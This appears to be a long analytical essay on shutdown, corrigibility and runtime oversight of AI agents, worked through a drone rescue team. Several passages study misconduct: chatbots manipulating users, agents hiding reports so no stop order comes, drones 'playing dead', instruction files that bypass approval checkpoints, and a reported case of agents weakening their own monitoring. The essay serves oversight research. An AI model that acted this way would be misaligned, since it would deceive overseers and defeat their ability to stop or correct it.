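Carey and Everitt give the example of a chatbot whose goal is to keep its user talking. Continuing the conversation is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 to her, depending on whether she values it, and shutdown is always worth 0. The chatbot first chooses whether to manipulate her. She then asks for what she wants, or for the opposite if the chatbot manipulated her, and the chatbot chooses whether to obey.

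| Policy | Result if she values the conversation | Result if she doesn't | Expected utility | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect and obey | Continues: 1 | Stops: 0 | 1/2 | None |
| Respect and invert | Stops: 0 | Continues: −1 | −1/2 | Obedience |
| Manipulate and obey | Stops: 0 | Continues: −1 | −1/2 | Vigilance |
| Manipulate and invert | Continues: 1 | Stops: 0 | 1/2 | Obedience |

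The chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she says is as good for her as the honest one, because it works out her real wishes from the distorted request. Surprisingly, it doesn't violate vigilance. A user who dislikes the conversation asks it to continue, but the chatbot stops anyway, so she didn't need to ask it to stop. The fault appears only if we force her request to be "stop", because the chatbot then continues.

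Caution is always safe in this example because stopping the chatbot never does any harm. Suppose instead that the planning agent has deleted every other copy of the search map. The team would lose 10 points by stopping the agent and 4 by letting it continue with a poor plan. The commander is right to leave it running, and the agent would stop if she told it to, but the team still ends up at −4.

### Doing what she wants and doing what she says

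Constant supervision is often impractical, so one might settle for an agent that stops when it should, with or without a request. Carey and Everitt call an agent *shutdown aligned* if it stops whenever carrying on would be worse on average than stopping, given the person's information. The chatbot that manipulates and inverts is shutdown aligned. Shutdown alignment combined with caution also guarantees a non-negative expected result, by almost the same proof.

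It doesn't guarantee that she can change her mind. *Non-obstruction*, an idea from Alexander Turner, requires the agent to do at least as well as shutdown even if the person's values and behaviour were different. Suppose the chatbot's user now cares only about being obeyed, scoring 1 when it does as she says and −1 when it doesn't. The manipulating chatbot served her old wishes well, but it always does the opposite of what she says. It obstructs her new wishes because it scores −1, while shutting it down would score 0 on average.

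Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when it is non-obstructive under every change that doesn't make the person less vigilant. This condition does not require caution, so the planning agent with the only map meets it.

| Agent | Shutdown instructable | Shutdown aligned | Non-obstructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that respects and obeys | Yes | Yes | Yes |
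| Chatbot that manipulates and inverts | No, it disobeys | Yes | No |
| Planning agent with the only map | No, stopping it is costly | Yes | Yes |

Non-obstruction is probably the most important of the three for a rescue commander. Her aims change as reports come in, so an agent that correctly guessed her priorities in the morning may be wrong by noon.

### Hiding bad news and still passing

Carey and Everitt state that an agent that is cautious and ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown by withholding information. Their definition doesn't seem to support this. Vigilance depends on what the person knows, so an agent can ensure it by keeping her ignorant, as long as things go well enough on average.

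Suppose a drone's route is dangerous 20% of the time. Flying on is worth −10 if the route is dangerous and 3 if it is safe, and stopping is worth 0. A commander who sees every danger report stops the drone whenever the route is dangerous, for an average of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. If software hides all the reports, she always lets the drone fly, for an average of 2.4 − 0.2 × 10 = 0.4. That is better than always stopping, so she counts as vigilant. The drone would obey a stop order and stopping does no harm, so the design passes all three conditions, even though the software has prevented every stop order she would have given. The design would fail only if more than about 23% of routes were dangerous.

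A verifier can catch this with one more intervention. The verifier runs each scenario twice, once with the software's selection of reports and once with all of them, and looks for cases where the commander stops the drone only in the second run. Some differences will be harmless, because a screen full of trivial reports can also make her miss the important one.

The definition also allows other kinds of influence. In Carey and Everitt's example, an agent cures cancer while manipulating a person into giving it more computing power. The person benefits overall, so vigilance doesn't require her to stop the agent. An agent could also frighten her into stopping it too often, since a person can request needless shutdowns and still count as vigilant. Carey and Everitt defined the conditions by behaviour rather than intention, partly because behaviour is easier to test.

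### When waiting for the person is a mistake

So far the agent's goals could be anything, but an agent that wants what the person wants might leave the off switch alone. The *off-switch game*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, gives some support to this idea. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. Suppose its action is worth 4 or −6 to her with equal probability, and only she knows which. Acting at once is worth −1 on average and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 2 on average, because she stops the action only if it is bad.

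*The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that this depends heavily on her being the best source of information. If the agent can learn the same thing elsewhere, it may prefer to disable the switch, find out, and then decide. If she makes mistakes, an agent that acts on the preferences it infers can do better for her than one that follows her literal instructions.

Another problem arises when the person and the agent each know something the other doesn't, as a commander and a drone usually do. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that the agent may then do best by bypassing the person, even if she is perfectly rational and it has exactly her goals. In the paper's example, an assistant has code that deletes files. Only the person knows which operating system version she has, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. The four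 combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Her system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs the code for 1.0 without asking and waits only with the code for 2.0, for an average payoff of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Requiring that the person can always stop the assistant therefore lowers the average payoff by 3/4 in this example.

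Giving the person in charge more information doesn't reliably make the assistant wait for her approval. In a variant with three versions, the assistant always waits if she can see only the first digit of the version number, but if she can see the whole number, the best plan has it run one kind of code without asking. Letting the assistant send more messages can also make it wait less. If the person doesn't draw conclusions from the assistant's decision to wait, giving her more information can even make their shared result worse, which would give a well-meaning assistant a reason to keep things from her.

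Garber and colleagues also prove that if the assistant can report everything it observes, at least one of the best plans has it always wait. In the file example, complete reports raise the average to (3 + 5)/4 = 2, which is higher than the average from bypassing her. This is a good argument for complete reports from the drones, although the model assumes that reading them takes no time and that asking does not reduce the payoff.

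Designers can also force the agent to wait. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks five goals for the agent. Deferring to the person always comes before the task, and preserving the off switch, telling the truth and limiting side effects come in between. Nayebi proves that such an agent waits regardless of what it and the person can each see, but also that waiting alone doesn't ensure a good result for the person. The proof that the result is non-negative assumes that she is vigilant, and doesn't require the agent to ensure that she is. An agent can also meet the truthfulness goal by saying nothing, because the goal requires only that whatever it says is true.

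*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to repeated choices. At each step the agent either acts or asks, and the person either trusts or oversees it. If the two sides' incentives meet a certain condition and asking is a burden for the agent, then any extra autonomy that benefits the agent can't harm the person. But her oversight takes effect only when the agent asks. A forced request to stop has no effect on an agent that never asks, so the game doesn't provide obedience in Carey and Everitt's sense. It is better suited to deciding when a drone should consult its commander than to checking whether she can overrule it.

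### Two commanders, sub-agents and filters

The guarantee from the three conditions covers one AI system and one person's request. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) leaves a full analysis of incentives among several agents to future work, and notes that agents who anticipate one another can have influences the causal diagram doesn't show. Of the extensions below, only the one to sub-agents has a published proof. The others rest on informal arguments from the definitions.

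The original proof already covers sub-agents, because S = 0 requires them to stop too. If a drone passes its search to another drone and then lands, it has disobeyed unless the other drone also stops. The check will miss this unless the engineer includes the second drone in S. Nayebi extends the guarantee to agents that create others over many steps and learn their goals imperfectly, but the extended guarantee only limits the probability of failure.

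Suppose either of two commanders, silver and bronze, can always stop the drone, and neither can cancel the other's stop order. The proof then applies to bronze if we treat silver as part of her surroundings, and to silver if we treat bronze the same way. Each commander's expected utility, by her own measure, is therefore non-negative, provided she is vigilant and stopping is no loss to her. However, a false alarm by either one ends the flight. If silver can cancel bronze's order, the drone no longer obeys bronze in the required sense, and bronze has to rely on silver's vigilance. If a stop needs orders from both, neither commander's own vigilance is enough to protect her.

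**An agent that filters another's reports.** Suppose a drone reports each obstacle once, to keep the radio channel free, and a separate program passes on only reports that arrive twice, to suppress false alarms. Together, these rules keep every obstacle off the commander's screen. A verifier that checks the drone and the filter separately would miss this, so it should treat them as one system with a joint first decision. To find out whether to change the drone or the filter, the verifier can force the filter to pass everything and repeat the check.

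### A particular person and an unknown utility

An agent is shutdown instructable only in relation to a particular person and interaction. If a new commander takes over who trusts the drones more, or reads the screen less often, the same software may no longer be shutdown instructable. The property also requires the commander to be vigilant with probability one, a standard no tired commander meets.

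Carey and Everitt defend this strictness on the grounds that a single lapse could be arbitrarily costly for some set of values. A team that can put a limit on its losses doesn't need to be so strict. If the commander fails to ask for a needed shutdown with probability q, and each lapse leaves her at most L worse off on average than stopping, the same proof gives

E[U] ≥ E[U₀] − qL.

With lapses in 1% of situations and a limit of 50 points, the guarantee weakens by half a point.

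The utility is a more serious obstacle. Vigilance and caution both refer to what the person really values, which nobody can write down exactly. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that if somebody could, developers could build an agent to maximise it and would have much less need for instructions. They suggest approximations, such as agents that explain the consequences of their plans, AI advisers that debate a plan's merits, and penalties for actions that are hard to reverse. How close these come to the formal conditions is an open question.

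Even shutdown needs a careful definition. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, ask whether an agent that shuts down in one setting will also shut down in a slightly different one. For agents that are close to optimal at a known goal, they prove that a small enough change adds less than one step to the upper limit on the average time to shutdown. The exception is an agent that "plays dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave, such as a drone that lands when told to and takes off again a minute later. The check should therefore continue for some time after the drone appears to have stopped.

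A rescue team may not need a full utility function, because vigilance only requires knowing whether carrying on is worse than stopping. The team can list situations in which everyone agrees that the commander should stop the drone, such as when a person is in its landing path, without scoring them. For each situation, the verifier checks that the warning reaches the commander's screen, that she gives the order to stop, and that the drone and everything it has started then stop. The check doesn't cover situations that the team can't agree on.

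## Checking teams whose agents are language models

An engineer can copy the mode changes of a drone's flight software into a model because somebody wrote them as rules. If a language model does the planning, as in the prototype by Merritt and colleagues, the engineer has no such rules to copy, because the language model's choices come from billions of numerical weights that nobody set by hand.

A language-model agent chooses among tools, which are programs it can call to read a map or send a drone somewhere, and fills in the details itself. If one of the tools runs code, the agent can do practically anything. It also communicates in free text, so a short list of signals such as "ok" and "danger" can't cover everything it may tell the commander. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, write that the same agent may take a different path each time it gets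 the same task, from a handful of steps to thousands. They conclude there is no single behaviour to verify in advance. A new version of the model may also behave differently, so test results for the old one don't automatically apply.

Their conclusion is slightly too strong. Model checkers work well with free choices, like the commander's in the small model of D4.1, but they need a complete list of what can happen. There are three ways to do without such a list for the language model itself.

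| Substitute | What goes in | What comes out | What it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model only the agent's surroundings | Its tools, permissions and approval points; its choices are arbitrary | A pass, or a run that breaks the requirement | The requirement holds whatever the agent chooses, if it can't get around the modelled tools |
| Check actions during the run | A rule, the proposed action and the actions so far | Allow, block, or ask a person | No action that breaks the rule goes ahead, if every action passes through the check and the record is accurate |
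| Run repeated trials | Test situations, an order and a deadline | How often the agent follows the order in time, with a lower bound | A minimum success rate, at a stated confidence, for this version in situations like those tested |

### Modelling everything except the agent

Suppose a language-model planner can ask a drone to drop a medical kit, which nobody can take back. A gate between the planner and the drone is in one of two states, "approved" or "not approved", and only the commander can approve. In either state, the planner may read the map, send a message, request a drop or do nothing. The gate passes on a request only when it is in "approved", and then returns to "not approved". The requirement

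AG(¬approved → AX ¬drop)

means that a drop never follows directly from a state without approval. The checker tries every sequence of choices by the planner and finds that the requirement holds. It still holds when the supplier replaces the language model, because the check never described the language model in the first place.

An arbitrary planner may also do nothing forever, so the requirement that a drone always lands after a stop order, AG(stop → AF landed), fails if the order goes to the planner. It can hold if the order goes directly to a flight controller that lands the drone whatever the planner does. This method can therefore verify the commander's stop order only if the order doesn't depend on the language model, which is a sensible way to build an emergency stop anyway. The method doesn't protect against a planner that persuades the commander to approve a bad drop, since an arbitrary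 planner can write anything.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proves a similar result for a gate that allows a tool call only if it can establish that the call keeps to a contract. Under four assumptions, the contract holds from its start until it closes, whatever calls the agent requests. The gate will sometimes refuse a harmless call because it can't establish that it is harmless, but the paper shows that no safe rule using the same information could be more lenient.

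These results hold only if the agents can't bypass the gate. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026), a study of instruction files for coding agents, notes that the surrounding software enforces some checkpoints, while others exist only because an instruction asks for them. Another instruction can remove a checkpoint of the second kind, or even get the agent past an enforced one, for example by telling it to add a "force" option to a command. A verifier should therefore exclude from the model any approval point that exists only as an instruction. Agents that write and run their own code are harder to contain, because the code might reach the drone without passing through the gate. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents had weakened its safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, so a verifier can't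 assume that the channel of control stays intact.

### One approval rule on a short trace

A check during the run examines a trace, which lists the agent's tool calls so far with their details and results. *Soteria* (2026) gives the example of a rule that a booking agent must look up a reservation before cancelling it. In symbols, every call cancel(x) needs an earlier call look-up(x′) with x = x′. Without the condition x = x′, looking up one customer's reservation would allow the agent to cancel anyone's.

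Approval rules also need to tie each approval to a specific action, but not all do. One example policy in Kaptein and colleagues lets a high-risk agent act outside the organisation as long as some human approval appears earlier in the trace, even if it was for a different action. For the rescue team, the rule should require approval of each irreversible action before it goes ahead.

Suppose the commander has approved one action, "drop one kit at site A", and the planner then proposes three drops in a row. The table compares three versions of the rule.

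| Proposed action | Any earlier approval | Earlier approval of the same action | Same action, each approval used once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop one kit at site A | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Drop one kit at site B | Allow | Block | Block |
| Drop another kit at site A | Allow | Allow | Block |

Only the strictest version limits the planner to what the commander approved. The check can enforce it by counting. For every irreversible action a with details x, and at every point in the trace,

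number of times carried out (a, x) ≤ number of approvals (a, x).

The engineer still has to decide which details make two actions "the same". A drop approved at 10:00 may have identical details at 10:20 even though somebody has since walked under the drone, so approvals should expire. The commander must also see the details that the check will compare. If the planner describes the action to her as "drop a kit at the school" but the call contains the coordinates of a car park, the action passes the check even though she approved something else. The prompt on her screen should therefore be generated from the call, not from the planner's description.

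The timing of a check matters as much as the rule it applies. A check that runs before each call prevents the drop at site B, while one that reads the log a minute later detects the breach only after the kit has gone. Checking the log afterwards may be the only option when another company runs the agent and supplies only its records. Checking afterwards is good enough for actions the team can undo, such as a change to a draft route.

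A review may also fail to stop the actions it rejects. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the action remains possible, from a gate, whose decision changes what happens next. To tell which one a team has, a tester can reject a harmless action and see whether it goes ahead. The tester should also switch the check off to see what the agents do. Kaptein and colleagues argue that, where regulation requires guarantees, agents should stop when the check is unavailable. A drone would then need a way to land that doesn't depend on the check.

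In their general framework, each rule returns a probability that the proposed action would break it, and the check combines these as

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ).

If 20 rules each return 0.05, v is about 0.64, so the check might block an action that scores low on every rule. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that current systems often use such scores as rough measures of severity instead of tested probabilities. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. The approval rule avoids the scoring problem because it always returns yes or no.

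*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two runs leave identical records but only one has drifted from its goal, a monitor that reads only the record can't judge both correctly. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help. For example, if the log contains "site clear" whether or not somebody is lying there, the check needs a new picture of the site or a person there.

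### A flood rescue with invented scores

*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) illustrates an approval gate with a flood rescue. Four residents are waiting at an apartment building, and planning software can send a boat through the short North Channel or on a longer detour to the south. A forecasting model gives the northern plan a success value of 0.92. It also outputs a support score of only 0.28, meaning that the forecast has little backing from the conditions the model was built for, and an out-of-distribution score of 0.82, meaning that the situation is unlike those conditions. Chang and Chang set these values by hand to show how the gate works.

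The gate holds the boat because the forecast fails the support test, despite the 0.92. It also identifies the missing evidence, a current view of the channel, and clears a drone to get it. Under the same-action rule, that clearance covers only the inspection, not sending the boat. The drone finds debris, so the gate rejects the northern route. It then clears the southern one, with the human incident commander's approval where the rules require it.

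The example shows that a gate can request evidence instead of only refusing. It doesn't show that the gate saves lives, because the debris in the channel is also part of the scenario Chang and Chang wrote. If the channel had been clear, the residents would have waited longer for nothing. Chang and Chang propose measuring such false holds in a future study.

Another weakness is that the gate checks only whether the entries in the record are consistent, not whether they are true. An agent that could write its own support score could enter 0.9 and send the boat. The rescue team would need to get that score from a source the planner can't edit.

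### Behavioural contracts and their tests

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) includes rules of this kind in a larger contract, which lists what must be true before the agent starts, what must stay true, what the agent is authorized to do, and how it should recover from a lapse. A single breach of a hard constraint breaks the contract, but the agent may breach a soft constraint if it recovers within k steps. An agent satisfies the contract if it meets the hard constraints throughout a session with probability at least p, and meets the recovery condition with at least the same probability.

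Bhardwaj tested a software library for such contracts on 200 scenarios with seven language models, in 1,980 sessions. Compliance with hard constraints was between 88% and 100%. The library detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft breaches per session that agents without contracts missed, which is to be expected if nothing was checking for them. Recovery rates ranged from 17% to 100% across the models, and were 100% for the most advanced. Each check took less than ten milliseconds.

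Those speeds would suit a rescue team, but 88% is too low for approving irreversible actions. A gate that blocked every breach would score 100% by construction, so the lower results suggest that some hard constraints in the tests had no gate. The method also scores each turn separately from earlier turns, so an engineer using it for the same-action rule would have to keep a list of unused approvals in the current state.

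A contract can also easily be too narrow. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes that a contract accept a class of valid outcomes, including a justified refusal or a handover to a person, instead of one fixed sequence of calls. If the contract required a fixed sequence, a planner could fail the test because it consulted the commander when it wasn't sure. Even good contracts for individual agents may not be enough, as *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) argues for some human-agent collectives.

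### Counting how often an order works

Sometimes the commander's order has to go through the language model, for example when she tells it to abandon a search plan and divide the drones differently. A gate can't make the model replan well, so the remaining option is to test it by giving the order in many situations, setting a deadline and counting late responses as failures.

Suppose the planner follows the order within the time limit in 297 of 300 trials. The observed rate is 99%, but the lower bound at 95% confidence is about 97.4%. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents whose behaviour varies, passes an agent only if the lower bound reaches the required rate, so the planner would pass if that rate were 97% but not if it were 98%. Even with no failures, it takes 299 trials to establish a rate of 99% at this confidence level, and 2,995 to establish 99.9%.

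These figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Running ten situations 30 times each gives 300 trials, but the team learns little about an eleventh situation. OpenAI met this problem in 2026 during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. The company paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited use. A rescue team should likewise keep testing after deployment and restart its trial count whenever the supplier changes the model.

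Two agents may also fail together. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents were copies of the same model, they both failed on 90.0% of the missions on which either failed. Using two different models significantly weakened the link between their failures. Getting those models from different suppliers had no clear further effect.

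This matters when one copy of a model checks another copy's plans. If each copy failed on 10% of missions (an invented figure) and their failures were independent, both would fail on 1%. With the overlap found in the experiment, both would fail on about 9.5%, so the second copy would catch very little. Bhardwaj and colleagues also show how to calculate a lower bound on a whole team's reliability without assuming independence. On data from a four-stage process, the bound was about 0.25, and it rose to 0.41 when they used more measurements of how the stages succeed and fail together. Both bounds are low, but multiplying the stages' separate success rates would have meant assuming independence, which the experiments contradict.

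Trials can also help decide how often a person should check in. If each step is correct with probability at least p, given that the earlier ones were, then L steps in a row are all correct with probability at least pᴸ. Li and colleagues use this to find the longest gap between checks that keeps this probability at or above a target. With p = 0.95 and a target of 0.5, the gap is 13 steps. Raising the target to 0.9 reduces it to two steps, which may require more checking than a commander can manage. They also call for a check before every irreversible action.

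### How people supervise these agents

People who use language-model agents mean different things by "human control". In *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) compared two new Reddit communities in January and February 2026. Members of the first, which was about running agents on one's own computer, discussed permissions, limits and how to undo mistakes. Members of the second, which was about a social network for agents, worried more about identity, trust and who was responsible for what agents posted. The researchers assigned 55% of the first community's discussion and 20% of the second's to the theme of human control.

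The difference in subject matter is believable, but the percentages are rough. The researchers sorted 698 discussions into just three topics, and a single analyst chose the labels. They put 79% of the second community's discussion under reliability and execution risk, which fits poorly with their description of that discussion as about trust and legitimacy.

There is more evidence about what people do, though most of it comes from programmers. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises a 2026 analysis by the AI company Anthropic of millions of interactions with its agents. New users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%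 for new users. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving each step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the figures don't show how many problems they missed.

Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Besides approving actions and interrupting the agent, these developers set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent and reviewed the results afterwards. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), a system that adjusts how much freedom a coding agent has, 11 preferred to check in at important milestones. Both samples are small, but neither suggests that people want to approve every action.

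When software requests approval for every action, users nearly always give it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for individual actions but rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. To measure attention directly, the company hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

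| Who stopped the dangerous command | Commands | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The tester | 143 | 13.6% |
| An automatic check | 937 | 89.0% |
| At least one of them | 943 | 89.6% |

Asking a person as well as running the automatic check would have stopped only six more commands. The testers also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as the session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Showing somebody a permission request doesn't ensure that they understand it, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) concludes from earlier research.

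Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automatic check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that constant requests don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the automatic check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

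The bigger problem for a rescue team is that the experiment used obviously dangerous commands. An automatic check would have no basis for flagging the crash at the hangar in D4.4, because only the silver commander knows about the medical supplies inside. The team could leave obviously dangerous commands to the automatic check, so that the commander can concentrate on plans and on irreversible actions where she may have information the software lacks.

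## What a passed check says about safety, responsibility and trust

Suppose the commander's control means that every request for manual control succeeds in the next step, AG(asking → AX manual), and safety means that the drone never collides, AG ¬collision. If she can ask during an emergency and might then steer into the other aircraft, no design can meet both requirements, and the checker will find a run that violates one of them. Refusing her request would violate the first requirement, while granting it would allow a run that ends in a collision. The designer could disable the request button during emergencies, but then the first requirement would no longer guarantee her control in those situations.

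Control and safety therefore need separate checks, and a design can pass either one without the other.

| | The commander can get control | The commander can't get control |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | The drone grants requests in clear air, and she flies it well | The drone avoids every obstacle by itself and ignores her |
| **Unsafe** | The drone grants requests beside another aircraft | The drone refuses because of a false alarm and drifts into a wall |

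Above a crowd, a safe drone that ignores its commander is better than a dangerous one that obeys. Control still matters, because a drone that never hits anything can fly away from a casualty, and nobody can send it back if it ignores its commander.

### Whether intervention improves results

The safe and controllable design relies on the commander's skill. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two combined. On average, the combination did better than people alone but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The shortfall appeared in tasks that involved making decisions, and the combination did better in tasks that involved creating content.

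The result also depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. Combining them tended to beat either alone if people were better, but tended to do worse than the AI alone if the AI was better. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%, so people must have introduced more errors into the AI's answers than they corrected.

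The same arithmetic applies to overrides. When there are only two options, an override corrects a wrong decision but spoils a right one, so overrides help only if more than half of them correct mistakes. Suppose a drone makes 95 good decisions out of 100 and the commander overrides ten. Even if she catches all five mistakes, she also spoils five good decisions, and the team gains nothing. As the drone improves, she has to be more selective for her overrides to help.

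Later experiments had broadly similar results. In October 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult cases. Doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In Anthropic's 2026 test with dangerous commands, people likewise added little to the automatic check.

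This evidence is a reason to ask for the commander's approval less often, but we can learn much less from it about the value of an emergency override. An override is valuable on the rare flights when the software has failed, and those flights barely affect averages over routine tasks.

### From a proof to a certificate

The drone team must persuade someone outside the team to let it fly. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems*, define certification as an independent body's decision on whether a system complies with regulations, which they call a legal rather than a scientific assessment. A proof is evidence the team can submit to that body, so *Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* presents its model checking as only "a step toward" certification.

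The team can present its evidence as an assurance argument, which divides a main claim into smaller ones and supports each separately. For example, the main claim might be that the bronze commander gets manual control within two seconds whenever it is safe.

| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The design follows the rule | Model checking, with tests for vacuous passes |
| The model includes the events that matter | Hazard analysis; accident reports replayed in the model |
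| The drone's software follows the design | A check of the program; simulator tests |
| The sensors usually distinguish real intruders from false alarms | Counts of both on test flights |
| The commander notices the problem and acts in time | Trials with real commanders at the end of a shift |
| The rule is acceptable | Review by pilots, rescue workers and the people below |

A proof settles only the claim in the first row. Suppose a reviewer is 95% sure of each of the six claims. The chance that at least one is false is at most 6 × 5% = 30%, whether or not the claims are independent, so the reviewer can be at least 70% sure of them all. A perfect proof raises that minimum to 75%. More work on the proof can't raise it further, so the team would do better to spend its remaining time on the sensors and the commander.

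Fisher and colleagues also propose a framework that divides an autonomous system into three layers. The reactions layer handles fast, low-level control, such as holding altitude or swerving. The rules layer applies explicit rules, such as the one in D4.1 that blocks manual control during an emergency. The principles layer handles situations where the rules conflict or don't cover the case, as when a failing drone can reach only the hangar or the car park.

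The layers need different kinds of evidence. Flight tests and control theory suit the reactions layer. Model checking suits the rules layer because engineers can write its rules as formulas. A model checker can also confirm that the drone applies a chosen principle, but it can't determine whether that principle was the right choice.

A certifier may need to know why a system acted as well as what it did. Fisher and colleagues compare a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit with one that speeds because it calculates that this is the only way to avoid an accident. Similarly, a drone's refusal looks the same from outside whether it has detected an aircraft or somebody has set its battery threshold too high, so its log should record the reason.

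They add that most standards contain little about autonomy, and that no tool can yet turn written standards into formal requirements automatically, so a person has to do it. Li and colleagues therefore ask what evidence connects the formal requirement to the goal that the responsible person or institution authorised. For the hangar, the certifier would want to know who approved the public car park as the default, and whether that person had authority over it.

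### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires designers of high-risk systems to ensure that people can oversee these systems effectively during use, with measures that fit the risk, the degree of autonomy and the context. Overseers must, for example, be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state, which the designers of a drone would first have to define for flight.

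This duty does not apply yet. It was due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems and in August 2027 for those built into products, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason was to give companies access to the necessary standards and guidelines before the duties begin.

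The duty may also cover only part of the drone team. For unmanned aircraft, the Act leaves the detailed requirements to aviation law. Similarly, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the European Commission to write the high-risk requirements for machinery into the machinery rules. However, the Act lists software that sets priorities for dispatching emergency services as high-risk in its own right. The planning agent could therefore come directly under Article 14 while the drones it directs do not.

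The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 (January 2023 version) requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require that anyone be able to take manual control of an armed drone in flight. A drone might comply because its commander carefully chose the area, the time and the kind of target before launch, and still fail every formula for control after launch. Passing a formal check of manual control would not show compliance either, because the check does not assess the quality of the commander's judgment.

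### Who could have prevented it

After an accident, investigators want to know who could have prevented it. Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues, in *Collective Responsibility in Multiagent Settings*, answer this with the strategies of ATL. They define several kinds of responsibility, each of which can belong to one member or to a group:

- **Forward-looking responsibility.** The group has a strategy that ensures a result, and no smaller part of the group has one.
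- **Backward-looking responsibility.** The result has happened, the group had a strategy to avoid it at some earlier point, and no smaller part of the group had one.
- **Blameworthiness.** The group is responsible in the backward-looking sense and also had a uniform strategy to avoid the result, so what its members could observe was enough to act on.
- **Accountability.** Somebody gave the group a task, it had a uniform strategy to complete the task, and the task remains undone.
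- **Sanctionability.** The group is blameworthy for something that a norm forbids and penalises.

Suppose a false alarm makes a drone refuse the bronze commander's request and fly away. The team then finds the casualty under the slab too late. The silver commander could have sent the team's second drone to look, but she didn't.

After the refusal, the bronze commander had no strategy of her own, so she is not responsible by herself. She and the drone could have found the casualty together if it had granted her request. But in the small model the drone has only one action in each state, so it could not have done anything else. The designer who wrote the rule had a choice, but the definitions can't identify the designer unless the model includes one. An engineer can add a first move in which the designer chooses the rule. That would also help with the tracing condition, which requires a person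 who understands the system and can answer for it.

The silver commander is responsible by herself, because sending the second drone would have been enough. She is also blameworthy, even though she couldn't tell the false alarm from a real one, because the plan "send the second drone whenever the first refuses" works in both situations and is therefore uniform. This verdict seems harsh if the second drone was on its way to another casualty. The definition covers only whether she could have avoided this result, and leaves out any harm that avoiding it would have caused elsewhere. The engineer can correct for this by checking whether the commander had a strategy that saved both people. If every option was uncertain, the engineer also needs probabilities. *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) provides a logic for such cases and an efficient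 way to check its formulas.

Sometimes only a group is responsible. *Responsibility Research for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues, 2021) describes a traveller who dies of thirst after one companion poisons his water canteen and another empties it. Neither companion could have saved him alone, because he would have drunk poison if the canteen had not been emptied, and he would still have had no water if it had not been poisoned. The same thing happens in the drone team if it needs both a second visit to a site and the drone's last picture of it to find a casualty, but the planning agent routes the drone away and a filter deletes the picture as blurred. Correcting only one of these errors would not have been enough to find her.

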